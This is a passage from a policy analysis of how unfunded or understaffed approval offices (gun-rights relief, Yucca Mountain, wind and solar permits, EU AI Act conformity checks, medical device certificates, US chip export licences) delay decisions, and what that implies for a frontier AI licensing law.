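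Only the last step took place abroad, but that put the treatment outside a supervised trial and, as with the horses, out of reach of the officials who would have monitored it. The parents later declined further tests of the boy's mitochondria unless he needed them for medical reasons. An American trial could not have forced them to agree, but it would probably have enrolled several families and planned years of follow-up.

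The United Kingdom chose to license the treatment. The House of Commons debated it publicly and approved it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The fertility regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017 and considers each patient's case separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. At birth, the share of the children's mitochondrial DNA that carried the mother's fault ranged from undetectable to 16 per cent, below the level that usually causes disease.

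Even with a working regulator and a willing clinic, the United Kingdom took ten years to go from the vote to a published report of eight births. This suggests that the American rider has prevented fairly few births so far, although more women than that might want the treatment. Researchers estimated in 2015 that women at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease had nearly 800 births a year in the United States. Even without the rider, the FDA might have refused or delayed trials, since its advisers had raised doubts about the evidence in 2014.

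State law explains much less here than it did with horses. Some states restrict embryo research, but no state law shut down an existing treatment programme the way Texas and Illinois shut down the slaughterhouses. A clinic could also have chosen a more permissive state. It is less certain what the FDA would have approved.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Embryo editing itself has moved abroad much less. China imprisoned He Jiankui for his experiment, and dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. An American company therefore cannot simply take its work to a foreign clinic the way horse dealers could take their animals to a Canadian slaughterhouse.

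Preventive, a San Francisco company that announced about $30 million in funding in 2025, has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a smaller company, Bootstrap Bio, has reportedly looked at Honduras. Preventive has said it will first research whether editing can be safe. It can do much of that research in the United States and would need another country only when it was ready to try for a pregnancy, so until then the rider delays it very little.

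## Whether courts make an unfunded permit office act

A company whose application has stalled can ask a federal court to order a decision. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how US agencies must behave, lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The outcome depends largely on who caused the delay. A court can do very little if Congress provided no money, but it can order officials to start work if they have money and refuse to use it. It can also strike down a procedure they invent that blocks approvals without a good reason. Even successful lawsuits have taken months or years.

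### Congress stops gun-rights applications

Federal law bars people with felony convictions, and several other groups, from having guns. The Gun Control Act of 1968 lets them apply to regain their gun rights if they are unlikely to endanger the public and relief would not be contrary to the public interest. For decades, the applications went to ATF, the federal firearms bureau. It is a crime for applicants to have a gun while they wait for an answer.

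In October 1992 Congress barred ATF from spending money on these applications, and it has renewed the rider ever since. It later exempted corporations but not individuals. Members of Congress objected to the work itself, unlike the sponsors of the horse rider. According to the Justice Department's *Application for Relief from Disabilities Imposed by Federal Laws* (2026), a Senate committee found that ATF spent about 40 staff-years annually on the applications and wanted agents to investigate violent crime instead. Members also complained that ATF had restored rights to some people who were still dangerous.

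Thomas Bean, a Texas gun dealer, tried to get around the rider through the courts. After a Mexican court convicted him of bringing ammunition into the country, he applied to ATF for relief, and ATF returned his application unprocessed. The law allows an applicant to go to court if the government has "denied" relief, so Bean argued that ATF's refusal to look at his application amounted to a denial. A district judge agreed and restored his rights, and an appeals court upheld the decision.

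The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Bean* (2002). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a denial is a decision against the applicant and that ATF had made no decision. The Violence Policy Center's *In Unanimous Ruling, U.S. Supreme Court Shuts Door on NRA-Backed Federal Guns-for-Felons*, a statement from a gun-control group, quotes his conclusion that "mere inaction by ATF" gave a district court no power to act on the application. He also thought officials were better placed than judges to investigate whether someone was dangerous. In *Bean v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms* (2003), the Fifth Circuit withdrew its earlier ruling.

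*Bean* supports a fairly narrow rule that a court will not decide in an agency's place when the law allows appeals only against denials and Congress has forbidden the agency to decide. Congress can write a different rule, as it did in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seeking compensation from the government treat six months of silence as a refusal and sue.

In 2005, the Supreme Court held in another man's case that foreign convictions do not trigger the gun ban, so Bean no longer needed relief from it. An applicant who cannot get a permit can sometimes do better by arguing that he does not need one.

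### The Justice Department moves the task to another office

The rider stopped nearly all individual applications for more than 32 years. In March 2025 the Attorney General, who by then had authority over ATF, moved the task from the bureau to elsewhere in the Justice Department. The following month the department restored the rights of ten people. It then assigned the Office of the Pardon Attorney, which normally advises the president on clemency, to build a permanent programme.

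Late in his case, Bean had made a similar argument that the Treasury Secretary, who oversaw ATF at the time, could still grant relief despite the rider on the bureau's funds. The Justice Department pointed out in its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* that he had not made the argument before. In 2025 the department adopted much the same reasoning.

The department's lawyers argued that the rider restricted only ATF's money, because Congress had attached it to ATF's account and applied it to "the funds appropriated herein", while other riders in the same law covered all the money the law provided. They also argued that Congress had wanted to save ATF agents' time, which the new programme would not use. Their reading of the funding rider is reasonable. A gun-safety group objected that another rider, dating from 1994, forbids transferring ATF's "functions, missions, or activities" to other agencies.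 The department replied that the task had always belonged to the Attorney General and that ATF had not been doing it. That answer is less convincing, because the department's regulations assigned the task to ATF until March 2025.

Courts do not appear to have ruled on the question, and an opponent might have trouble taking it to court as the Humane Society did with the horse rider. Meanwhile, the programme has gone ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Justice Department creates a new pathway to restore gun rights* (2026) reported that the department published proposed criteria in July 2025 and finalised them on 17 August 2026. The department had received 15,559 comments, most of them form letters, and about 91 per cent of all the comments were broadly in favour.

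The Justice Department planned to open applications to invited candidates on 25 September and to the public on 4 November, according to its *Federal Firearm Rights Restoration*. It would accept only the first 5,000 public applicants, then 500 more from January 2027, when it would also begin charging a fee. The department's own limits, rather than a ban by Congress, would therefore keep many people waiting.

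### The nuclear regulator stops work with money in hand

Officials stopped the review of the Yucca Mountain project while they still had money to continue it. Congress had chosen this site in Nevada for the country's most radioactive waste. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act required the Department of Energy to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, for permission to build there. The NRC then had three years to approve or reject the application, or four if it explained the delay.

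The department applied in June 2008. The Obama administration opposed the site, and in 2010 the department tried to withdraw its application, but an NRC licensing board refused. That October the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told staff to end the review anyway. Congress provided a small sum in fiscal 2011 to close down the review and nothing in the next two years. South Carolina and Washington, which were storing waste that might have gone to Nevada, asked a court to order the NRC to resume the review.

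The D.C. Circuit gave Congress a year to settle the matter and, when Congress did nothing, ruled two to one for the states in *In re Aiken County* (2013). The NRC had at least $11.1 million available for the review, and Judge Brett Kavanaugh held that it had to use the money. The agency could not refuse because the sum was too small to finish the job, or because it expected Congress to provide no more. It also could not treat small appropriations as a repeal of its duty to decide. But Kavanaugh accepted that if Congress appropriated nothing for a programme, the executive "obviously cannot move forward".

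Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order would achieve nothing. He predicted that the agency would spend part of the money unpacking its boxes and the rest packing them up again. The NRC had last asked for $99.1 million for a full year of the review, so the $11.1 million available would have paid for about six weeks at that rate. The agency had also dismantled the computer system that held the documents, moved the staff to other work and left 288 formal objections to the application unresolved.

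The NRC achieved somewhat more than Garland expected. Dacus (2025), the agency's head of congressional affairs, reported that the NRC had about $13.5 million unspent on the day of the ruling, by a slightly broader measure than the court used. The agency spent $8.4 million completing its safety report, $1.6 million on a supplement to the environmental study and $1.4 million on putting the documents into an electronic library. Staff finished the safety report in January 2015 and found that the plan met most requirements but that the Department of Energy still lacked some necessary land and water rights.

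A final decision also required a hearing on the objections, which the NRC could not afford. In 2022 Nevada, which had always opposed the site, asked for a smaller hearing on three arguments against the application, concerning climate change, land ownership and military aircraft crashes. Nevada estimated that the remaining money, then about $290,000, would pay for 1,000 hours of work. The NRC refused in March 2025, reasoning that *Aiken County* required it to proceed but left it free to choose how. It had less than $213,000 left and doubted that it could give every party a fair hearing with that amount. All five commissioners voted to refuse, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Affirmation Session* (2025).

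The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent $376 in June 2025 and had $208,718 left at the end of the month. It was still sending Congress regular reports on the money in May 2026, according to its *Letter to the Honorable Brett Guthrie, et al., from the NRC* (2026).

The review did not restart under the first Trump administration, which requested funding in fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020 but did not get it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In January 2026 the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) welcomed a federal request for other states to volunteer sites, but the Yucca Mountain application is still pending after eighteen years. An agency without money can neither approve nor reject an application, so opponents of a project can delay it but cannot get a final refusal.

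### Wind and solar decisions go to the Secretary's desk

The second Trump administration slowed wind and solar projects without relying on a shortage of money. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, the president ordered agencies to stop issuing new wind permits while they reviewed how the government approved such projects. In July the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land and its offshore leases, told staff to send wind and solar decisions to Secretary Doug Burgum's office.

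The instruction covered 69 kinds of decision, according to E&E News' *Interior directive*. They included leases, construction plans and opinions on endangered species, and each had to go through three levels of review, ending with Burgum. Latitude Media reported that career staff had normally handled this work. Officials said in the Interior Department's *Interior Ends Preferential Treatment for Unreliable, Subsidy-Dependent Wind and Solar Energy* (2025) that the extra review would make decisions thorough. The title makes it hard to believe that thoroughness was their only aim.

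In the queueing model above, this is like sending every application through one very busy reviewer, no matter how many staff work under that reviewer. Solar Builder's *U.S. court blocks ‘solar slowing’ Department of the Interior memo* estimated that the department's policies had blocked potentially hundreds of solar projects. PV Tech's *US judge temporarily lifts de facto blockade of solar and wind projects* (2026) put the affected wind and solar capacity at a reported 57 gigawatts. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) Both are trade publications, and some of those projects would probably have failed or run late anyway.

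Courts have mostly ruled against the administration. On 8 December 2025, Judge Patti Saris threw out the wind freeze in a case brought by 17 states and the District of Columbia. She held that the agencies had given no adequate reason for the freeze beyond the president's instruction, and that they could not put off applications indefinitely because the APA requires them to decide within a reasonable time. The government appealed, but appeals judges let it drop the appeal in June 2026, according to *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026).

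Developers challenged the sign-off rule separately. On 21 April 2026 Judge Denise Casper blocked it and four other policies while the case continued, as Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Blocks Trump Administration Policies Restricting Wind and Solar Permitting* explains. The government argued that the policies were reasonable and not final decisions that a court could review. Casper found that they were final and that the developers were likely to win at least some of their claims, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Renew Northeast v. United States Department of Interior* (2026). She objected mainly that officials had changed an established policy without properly explaining why.

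The order had limits. Lawyers at Holland & Hart told developers to document that they belonged to the groups that had sued, and warned that agencies might be slow to comply. In May, Burgum's department said it would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Trump administration to appeal court ruling against solar and wind crackdown*, 2026). In June, a judge rejected the government's attempt to end a lawsuit over the wind and solar policies (Farah, *Court rejects Trump bid to end lawsuit over solar and wind policies*, 2026).

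The Defense Department, which checks whether turbines would interfere with military activity, had also frozen wind projects. Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful* reported that an Oregon judge halted that freeze because the department had probably missed its legal deadlines. A fixed deadline makes such a case much easier to win because the applicant does not have to persuade a judge that the wait is unreasonable.

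These rulings support the rule that officials who have the means to process applications need a good, stated reason to stop or obstruct them. The rulings do not forbid slow review. An agency that documented real problems with its old procedure and gave the new one enough reviewers would be much harder to beat in court.

The restrictions also damaged talks in Congress on faster permits for energy projects of all kinds. Two leading Democratic negotiators, Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, broke off the talks in December 2025 after the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects under construction. A bipartisan Senate bill emerged later, but Law360's *Trump Admin Tests Permit Bill In Seeking Offshore Wind Redo* reports that one of its architects warned that further moves against wind and solar could derail it. By then the administration was trying to redo its approval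 of a wind project off Rhode Island, Whitehouse's state. Democrats had little reason to trade votes for faster permits if officials could still refuse to issue them to the industries Democrats favoured.

### When an office is slow because it is short of staff

An underfunded office that is trying to clear its backlog is in a stronger legal position than the NRC or the Interior Department. Judges usually weigh the length of the delay, any deadline in the law, the harm from waiting and the agency's other duties. The table shows six of the earlier rulings that Garland collected in his *Aiken County* dissent. They come from the same court, which hears many cases against federal agencies.

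| Case | Delay | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (1985) | 5 years | Refused to order action |
| International Chemical Workers (1992) | 3 years, then 6 | Refused at first, then ordered action |
| Grand Canyon Air Tour Coalition (1998) | 10 years | Refused to order action |
| United Mine Workers (1999) | 8 years past a legal deadline | Refused to order action |
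| Mashpee Wampanoag (2003) | 5 years | Told a lower court to consider the agency's resources |
| Core Communications (2008) | 3 years, then 6 | Refused at first, then ordered action |

Kavanaugh replied that most of the cases Garland cited had no fixed legal deadline, and that in the others the judges had made clear that their patience was limited. But even the applicants who eventually won waited six years, and a frontier model would be out of date by then.

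The court's 1991 ruling against Barr Laboratories is the closest case to a licensing backlog. The FDA was taking much longer than the law allowed to review generic drugs, and Barr asked for an order speeding up its applications. The judges refused because putting Barr first would only have made other companies wait longer. They noted that more resources might solve the problem but that a court could not provide them. Frontier AI has few applicants, so an order to decide one application would disrupt the queue less, but the agency would still need reviewers to carry it out.

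### A frontier AI licence that Congress does not fund

If Congress passed a licensing law like the MONITOR Act but provided no money to review models, a developer that sued would probably not get a licence. Under *Aiken County*, a court could not order the office to spend money it did not have, and officials who spent it anyway could face criminal charges under the Antideficiency Act. Under *Bean*, if the law allowed appeals only against denials, a judge could not review the model in the office's place. The licensing requirement would also remain in force, because courts are very reluctant to read a missing appropriation as the repeal of another law. They would probably not care whether members of Congress had wanted to save money or to slow AI.

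If the law gave the licensing power to the Commerce Secretary and Congress cut only the testing centre's budget, the Secretary could still get around the cut by assigning the work to another bureau that had money, much as the Attorney General did with gun rights. Congress could prevent this by naming a single office in the law and adding a rider that covered all federal funds, but a broader rider would be harder to present as ordinary cost-cutting.

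An administration might also tell developers that it would not punish unlicensed releases. In a part of *Aiken County* that neither of the other judges joined, Kavanaugh wrote that presidents may decline to prosecute people for policy reasons, and probably may decline to seek civil penalties too. The promise would not bind a later president. Federal law generally allows five years to bring such cases, a period that includes at least one presidential election, so a developer that relied on the promise would risk being punished by a new administration. Some companies might accept that risk for a product worth billions of dollars.

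Finally, a developer could challenge the licence requirement itself. When officials license speech, the Supreme Court requires them to decide promptly, and an office that could never decide would fail that test. Courts have not settled whether this rule applies to AI models. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that encryption source code is protected speech, but a model's trained parameters are mostly numbers that nobody wrote or can read. One commenter on the gun-rights rule made a related argument that a lifetime ban with no way to seek relief is constitutionally suspect. Judges who had accepted a licence as a reasonable safety measure might reconsider if it became a permanent ban that Congress never openly voted for.

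### A frontier AI licence that the executive does not staff

If Congress provided money but officials refused to hire reviewers or open applications, a developer would have a much better case. It could rely on *Aiken County*, particularly if the law set a deadline for decisions, and ask a court to order the office to begin work. A court might also block an instruction to send every application to a cabinet secretary, unless officials could explain why the earlier procedure had failed.

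A lawsuit might still take a long time to produce results. The NRC's review had been stopped for 34 months when the court ordered it to resume. The wind freeze lasted ten and a half months before Saris struck it down, and the sign-off rule lasted nine months before Casper blocked it. Delays of nine or ten months would matter a great deal in frontier AI, where developers release several new models a year. Even after losing, officials could spend the money on guidance and reports before deciding any applications, as the NRC did.

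An administration could also try to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. Presidents may not cancel an appropriation on their own, but they may ask Congress to do so and hold back the money while it considers the request. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it while the lawsuits continued. Lower courts have been stricter about other funds. Law360's *1st Circ. Agrees Feds Can't Block Climate, Infrastructure Funds* reported that an appeals court had upheld an order to release money for infrastructure, climate and farming programmes.

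Courts would give much more weight to an agency's motive than to Congress's. In the Barr case, the judges warned that an agency that acts in bad faith, for example by showing no interest in a legal deadline, will struggle to defend its priorities. A lawsuit can also expose internal messages. If an official had written that the office should stay empty to slow AI, that message would be some of the developers' best evidence.

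## Europe's AI Act and the shortage of standards and examiners

When an approval system lacks the people to run it, legislators can postpone the approval requirement. The shortage then delays the rules while products stay on sale, the opposite of what someone underfunding a licensing agency to slow AI would want. This happened in the European Union in 2026. The EU's AI Act was due to impose checks on "high-risk" AI systems from 2 August, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities and examiners were not ready in time. A law that took effect six days before the deadline postponed it by 16 months. The EU had also given medical device manufacturers more time in 2023, when it ran short of examiners, but by then the shortage had already held up products.

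### What a firm must do before selling a high-risk system

The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, covers two groups of high-risk systems. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as recognising faces, screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. The second is AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices and lifts. Most of these systems are much narrower than frontier models. A hiring tool may run on a frontier model, but the high-risk rules apply to the tool.

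Before selling such a system, a firm must meet requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness, as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) summarises them. It must then complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. Most makers of stand-alone systems do this themselves and need no one's permission to start selling.

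Other firms need a notified body, a company or institute that a national authority has designated to assess products. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules, biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone type that can need one. These systems identify or categorise people by features such as their faces. Even their makers can usually assess themselves if they follow recognised technical standards. Without such standards they have to hire a notified body, so late standards also create more work for the examiners.

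| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Original start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric | Usually the maker if it follows recognised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Other stand-alone systems | The maker | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Often a notified body, depending on the product's own law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

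A lack of examiners could block sales of some biometric systems and medical devices. A company selling hiring software would have faced higher costs and some legal uncertainty in August 2026, but it could have kept selling.

### Standards, authorities and examiners fall behind

The Act's requirements are broad, and firms rely on harmonised standards to turn them into technical instructions. Under the Act, a system that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025, then an extended one in August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the first standard came out only in October 2026, two months after the rules were originally due to start. It covers quality management at firms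 that supply AI systems, and the others are still in development.

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority, one to designate notified bodies and one to check that AI systems on sale follow the rules. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, reported in June 2026 that only nine of the 27 countries had named both. Twelve, including France and Germany, had got partway, and six had named neither.

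A country without the first kind of authority cannot designate notified bodies, though firms there can use one from another member state. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first body accredited to assess biometric AI under the Act. Two weeks later BSI (2026), a British competitor, announced a temporary accreditation from the Netherlands. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but it still needs a designation before it can issue certificates. (American proposals for private auditors of frontier models would likewise depend on someone approving enough of them in time.)

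Nobody appears to have planned this shortage. The standards committees had to turn phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into requirements a firm could test, for a technology that kept changing. Many governments were slow to pass the necessary laws. Companies supply many of the experts who write the standards, and some companies wanted a delay, but there is no good evidence that they held the work back on purpose. The Act allows the Commission to write substitute specifications, but the Commission had not done so.

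### Who asked for the delay and who opposed it

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The rules for stand-alone systems would apply six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, and the rules for products twelve months after. If the tools were not ready in time, the rules would still apply on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission argued that costs would rise and innovation would slow if the rules took effect before standards, authorities and examiners were in place. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

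Business groups mostly supported a delay. EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a paper on start-ups and small firms, warned that even if the standards came out in the first half of 2026, firms would have only a couple of months to apply them. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asked for a separate, faster law to postpone the rules, so that legislators would not have to rush the rest of the package. Two telecoms associations wanted the rules postponed until a year after the standards were in place.

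Some supporters disliked the Commission's floating date. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) welcomed the package but objected that companies could not plan around such a date. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for fixed dates. In March 2026 the Council, which represents national governments, and the responsible committees in Parliament both chose the Commission's two final deadlines as fixed dates.

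Consumer and digital rights groups opposed the delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, warned in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening the Act could overturn a careful balance of interests. Niestadt reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, working with LobbyControl, called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Civil society groups and trade unions had urged the Commission to leave the Act alone before it published the proposal.

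They lost heavily in June, when Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

The missing standards were probably not the only reason for the delay. In November 2024 EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" to make European companies more competitive, and the law that delayed the rules also loosened duties unrelated to standards, such as a requirement that firms ensure their staff understand AI. Some legislators would presumably have wanted a delay anyway. The shortage gave them an argument that was hard to answer, because even supporters of the Act could see that much of what was needed to apply it was missing. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar critical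 of the Act, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it demanded too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels had merely given itself more time.

### What the new law does about capacity

The new dates no longer depend on the standards, so the same problem could return in December 2027. The law does make it easier to become an examiner. A body that wants designation under both the AI Act and certain product laws can submit a single application. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already work under those product laws may assess AI in the products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That temporary power will expire about six months before the product rules start, so these bodies will need a full designation by then.

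Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, thinks the extra year is too short. It expects that designations may not begin until early 2027, which would leave less than two years to designate the examiners and then assess the devices, and it predicts bottlenecks towards the deadline. If Team-NB is right, the EU will again have to choose between delaying products and postponing the rules.

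The Act also exempts some existing systems. If a firm has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives firms a reason to launch before December 2027, and each postponement gives them longer to do so. A similar exemption in a frontier AI law would help the leading developers much less, because each new model would need its own licence.

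### Medical devices waited for certificates

The medical-device examiners had been through a shortage before. In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter regulation for medical devices, partly because a French company had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Manufacturers needed new certificates for many devices already on sale. More than fifty notified bodies had worked under the old rules, and each had to earn a new designation before it could issue these certificates. The regulation was due to apply from May 2020. In November 2019 only six bodies had been designated, and experts were already warning of a shortage, according to *First Netherlands-Based Notified Body Designated Under MDR* (Brennan, 2019). *Number 8* (Brennan, 2019) reported the eighth designation in mid-December.

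The EU moved the start to May 2021 because of the pandemic and let many old certificates run until May 2024. The number of notified bodies rose to 36 by early 2023, but the queue kept growing. In October 2022 the bodies told the Commission that they had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, but more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and that date.

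That forecast implies about 260 new certificates a month. At that pace, replacing the old certificates one for one would have taken nearly seven years. The work would have taken less time than that, because manufacturers planned to drop some products and could combine others, but the examiners clearly could not finish by the deadline. Manufacturers were partly at fault, because many applied late or sent incomplete files.

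In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association, manufacturers reported that certification typically took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as under the old rules. More than half planned to withdraw some of their devices, and about half planned to give the EU lower priority when launching new ones. The association wanted looser rules, and companies do not always carry out such plans, so these answers may exaggerate the damage. But doctors who specialize in children's heart disease also reported that manufacturers were withdrawing catheters used on newborns, which sell in such small numbers that a new certificate may cost more than the product earns.

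The Commission proposed an extension on 6 January 2023, and the extension became law by 20 March. Manufacturers could keep selling devices with old certificates until the end of 2027 for higher-risk types and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones, if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and signed an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. The EU also extended its deadlines for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024.

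The extension helped devices already on sale, but a new device still needed a certificate under the new regulation, and its manufacturer had to join the same queue. The shortage therefore delayed both the rules for old products and the launch of new ones. A new frontier model under a licensing law would be in the same position as a new device, unless legislators also let new models bypass the licensing agency.

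Legislators acted quickly in 2023 because hospitals stood to lose equipment that patients already depended on. They might feel less urgency about a model that nobody has used yet, although its developer would have far more money for lobbying than most catheter makers.

### The duties on frontier models started on time

The AI Act's separate rules on general-purpose models cover frontier models, and the 2026 law did not postpone them. Developers have had to comply since August 2025. A year later the AI Office, part of the Commission, gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit in charge of enforcing these rules had 36 people.

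These duties began without harmonised standards. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. It offered a code of practice instead. Developers can follow the code to show how they meet their obligations, but it does not give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would. Missing standards do not always force a postponement. The Commission had a substitute ready for a handful of large developers, which is much easier than providing one for every firm that sells hiring software or medical devices.

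Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a licence or other approval from it before release. A shortage of staff at the AI Office therefore does not delay their models.

The 2026 law also gives the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. In its proposal, the European Commission estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The preamble to the final law urges the Commission to provide enough permanent experts, but leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

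## Delays in United States export licences for AI chips

American companies need a licence before they can ship advanced AI chips to many foreign buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. It has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024, and many exporters report waits of six months or more. The departures probably explain only part of the delay. The average wait had already risen by 2024, and political appointees later paused applications and began reviewing individual cases themselves.

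### What the bureau licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are mainly commercial but could also help someone make weapons or abuse human rights, and of some less sensitive military goods, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2023. The same office handles firearms, oilfield equipment and chips, and most published figures combine them. The Commerce Department can also apply export controls to AI models, as it temporarily did to two of Anthropic's in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026).

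The bureau has nine days for an initial review of an application. It may then refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Disagreements go to senior committees. According to *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, regulations require the bureau to decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days. But if the bureau misses that deadline, the exporter does not automatically get a licence and has to keep waiting.

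### How long exporters wait

The best-known figures come from an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. It found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in Export Administration, the unit that handles applications, had left. Chip export licences took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the 38-day average for fiscal 2023. The bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023 and approved 85 per cent of them. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number processed fell by roughly a quarter in 2025.

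The comparison between 38 and 76 days is misleading because the first figure covers every kind of export, while the second comes from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association and covers only chips, including advanced ones going to allies such as Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023, and took an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year. The table adds earlier figures from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, and from two Reuters reports, one by Shepardson and one on the site MarineLink.

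| Year | Applications processed | Average days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 | Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg |
| Fiscal 2022 | – | 40 | Shepardson |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 | MarineLink |
| 2024 | – | 60 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 | Bureau of Industry and Security |

The average rose by 24 days between fiscal 2023 and 2025, and 22 of those days had been added by fiscal 2024, before the second Trump administration took office and the staff began to leave.

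The official average, however, covers only applications that the bureau has finished, so a case that has been open for a year does not yet affect it. This may be why exporters describe much longer waits. In the CSIS survey, which ran from January to March 2026, 56 per cent of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the 90-day limit. In July, the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, found that 31 per cent had licences pending for one to two years (Zheng, 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

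Each survey had 31 respondents, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer. Together, the figures suggest that an ordinary application takes about two months, while a smaller number, many involving chips or Chinese buyers, take far longer.

### Lost staff and harder cases

The licensing unit was thinly staffed long before 2025. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that it had 217 funded posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although applications had risen 53 per cent by 2023. GAO also criticised the bureau for having no long-term workforce plan. But flat staffing alone cannot explain the longer waits, because in fiscal 2021 the unit handled more applications than in 2023 and took an average of 26 days each.

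The applications had become harder to process. From 2022 the government imposed much stricter controls on exports to Russia and on advanced chips for China. Chinese cases were already slow, and Shepardson reported that they averaged 77 days in fiscal 2022, almost twice the overall figure. In the CSIS survey, companies with China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, of which there were only seven. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reported that permissions for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates required matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each case separately.

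Staff then left the bureau, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences, according to Bloomberg's sources. A former official, now a lawyer, said in a law firm's webinar that government cost-cutting had left the bureau so short of people that licensing was almost "stagnant", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

A rough calculation supports him. In fiscal 2023 the bureau processed about 174 applications per post in the licensing unit. If the unit had a fifth fewer people in 2025, it processed about 175 each, so the loss of staff could account for the whole fall in output. The match may be a coincidence, because some employees left partway through the year and a government shutdown closed much of the bureau for 43 days, about 12 per cent of the year. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that companies had submitted 15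 per cent fewer applications in 2025. That drop would have offset much of the lost capacity, which may explain why the official average rose by only two days.

### Pauses and personal reviews

Some applications waited because officials had decided not to process them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that the bureau put applications on hold in February 2025 during a review of export policy. The official in charge of the review had contributed to Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump presidency. The bureau resumed some licensing late that month, around when the official lost the post, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Bloomberg found evidence that a pause was still in effect in March.

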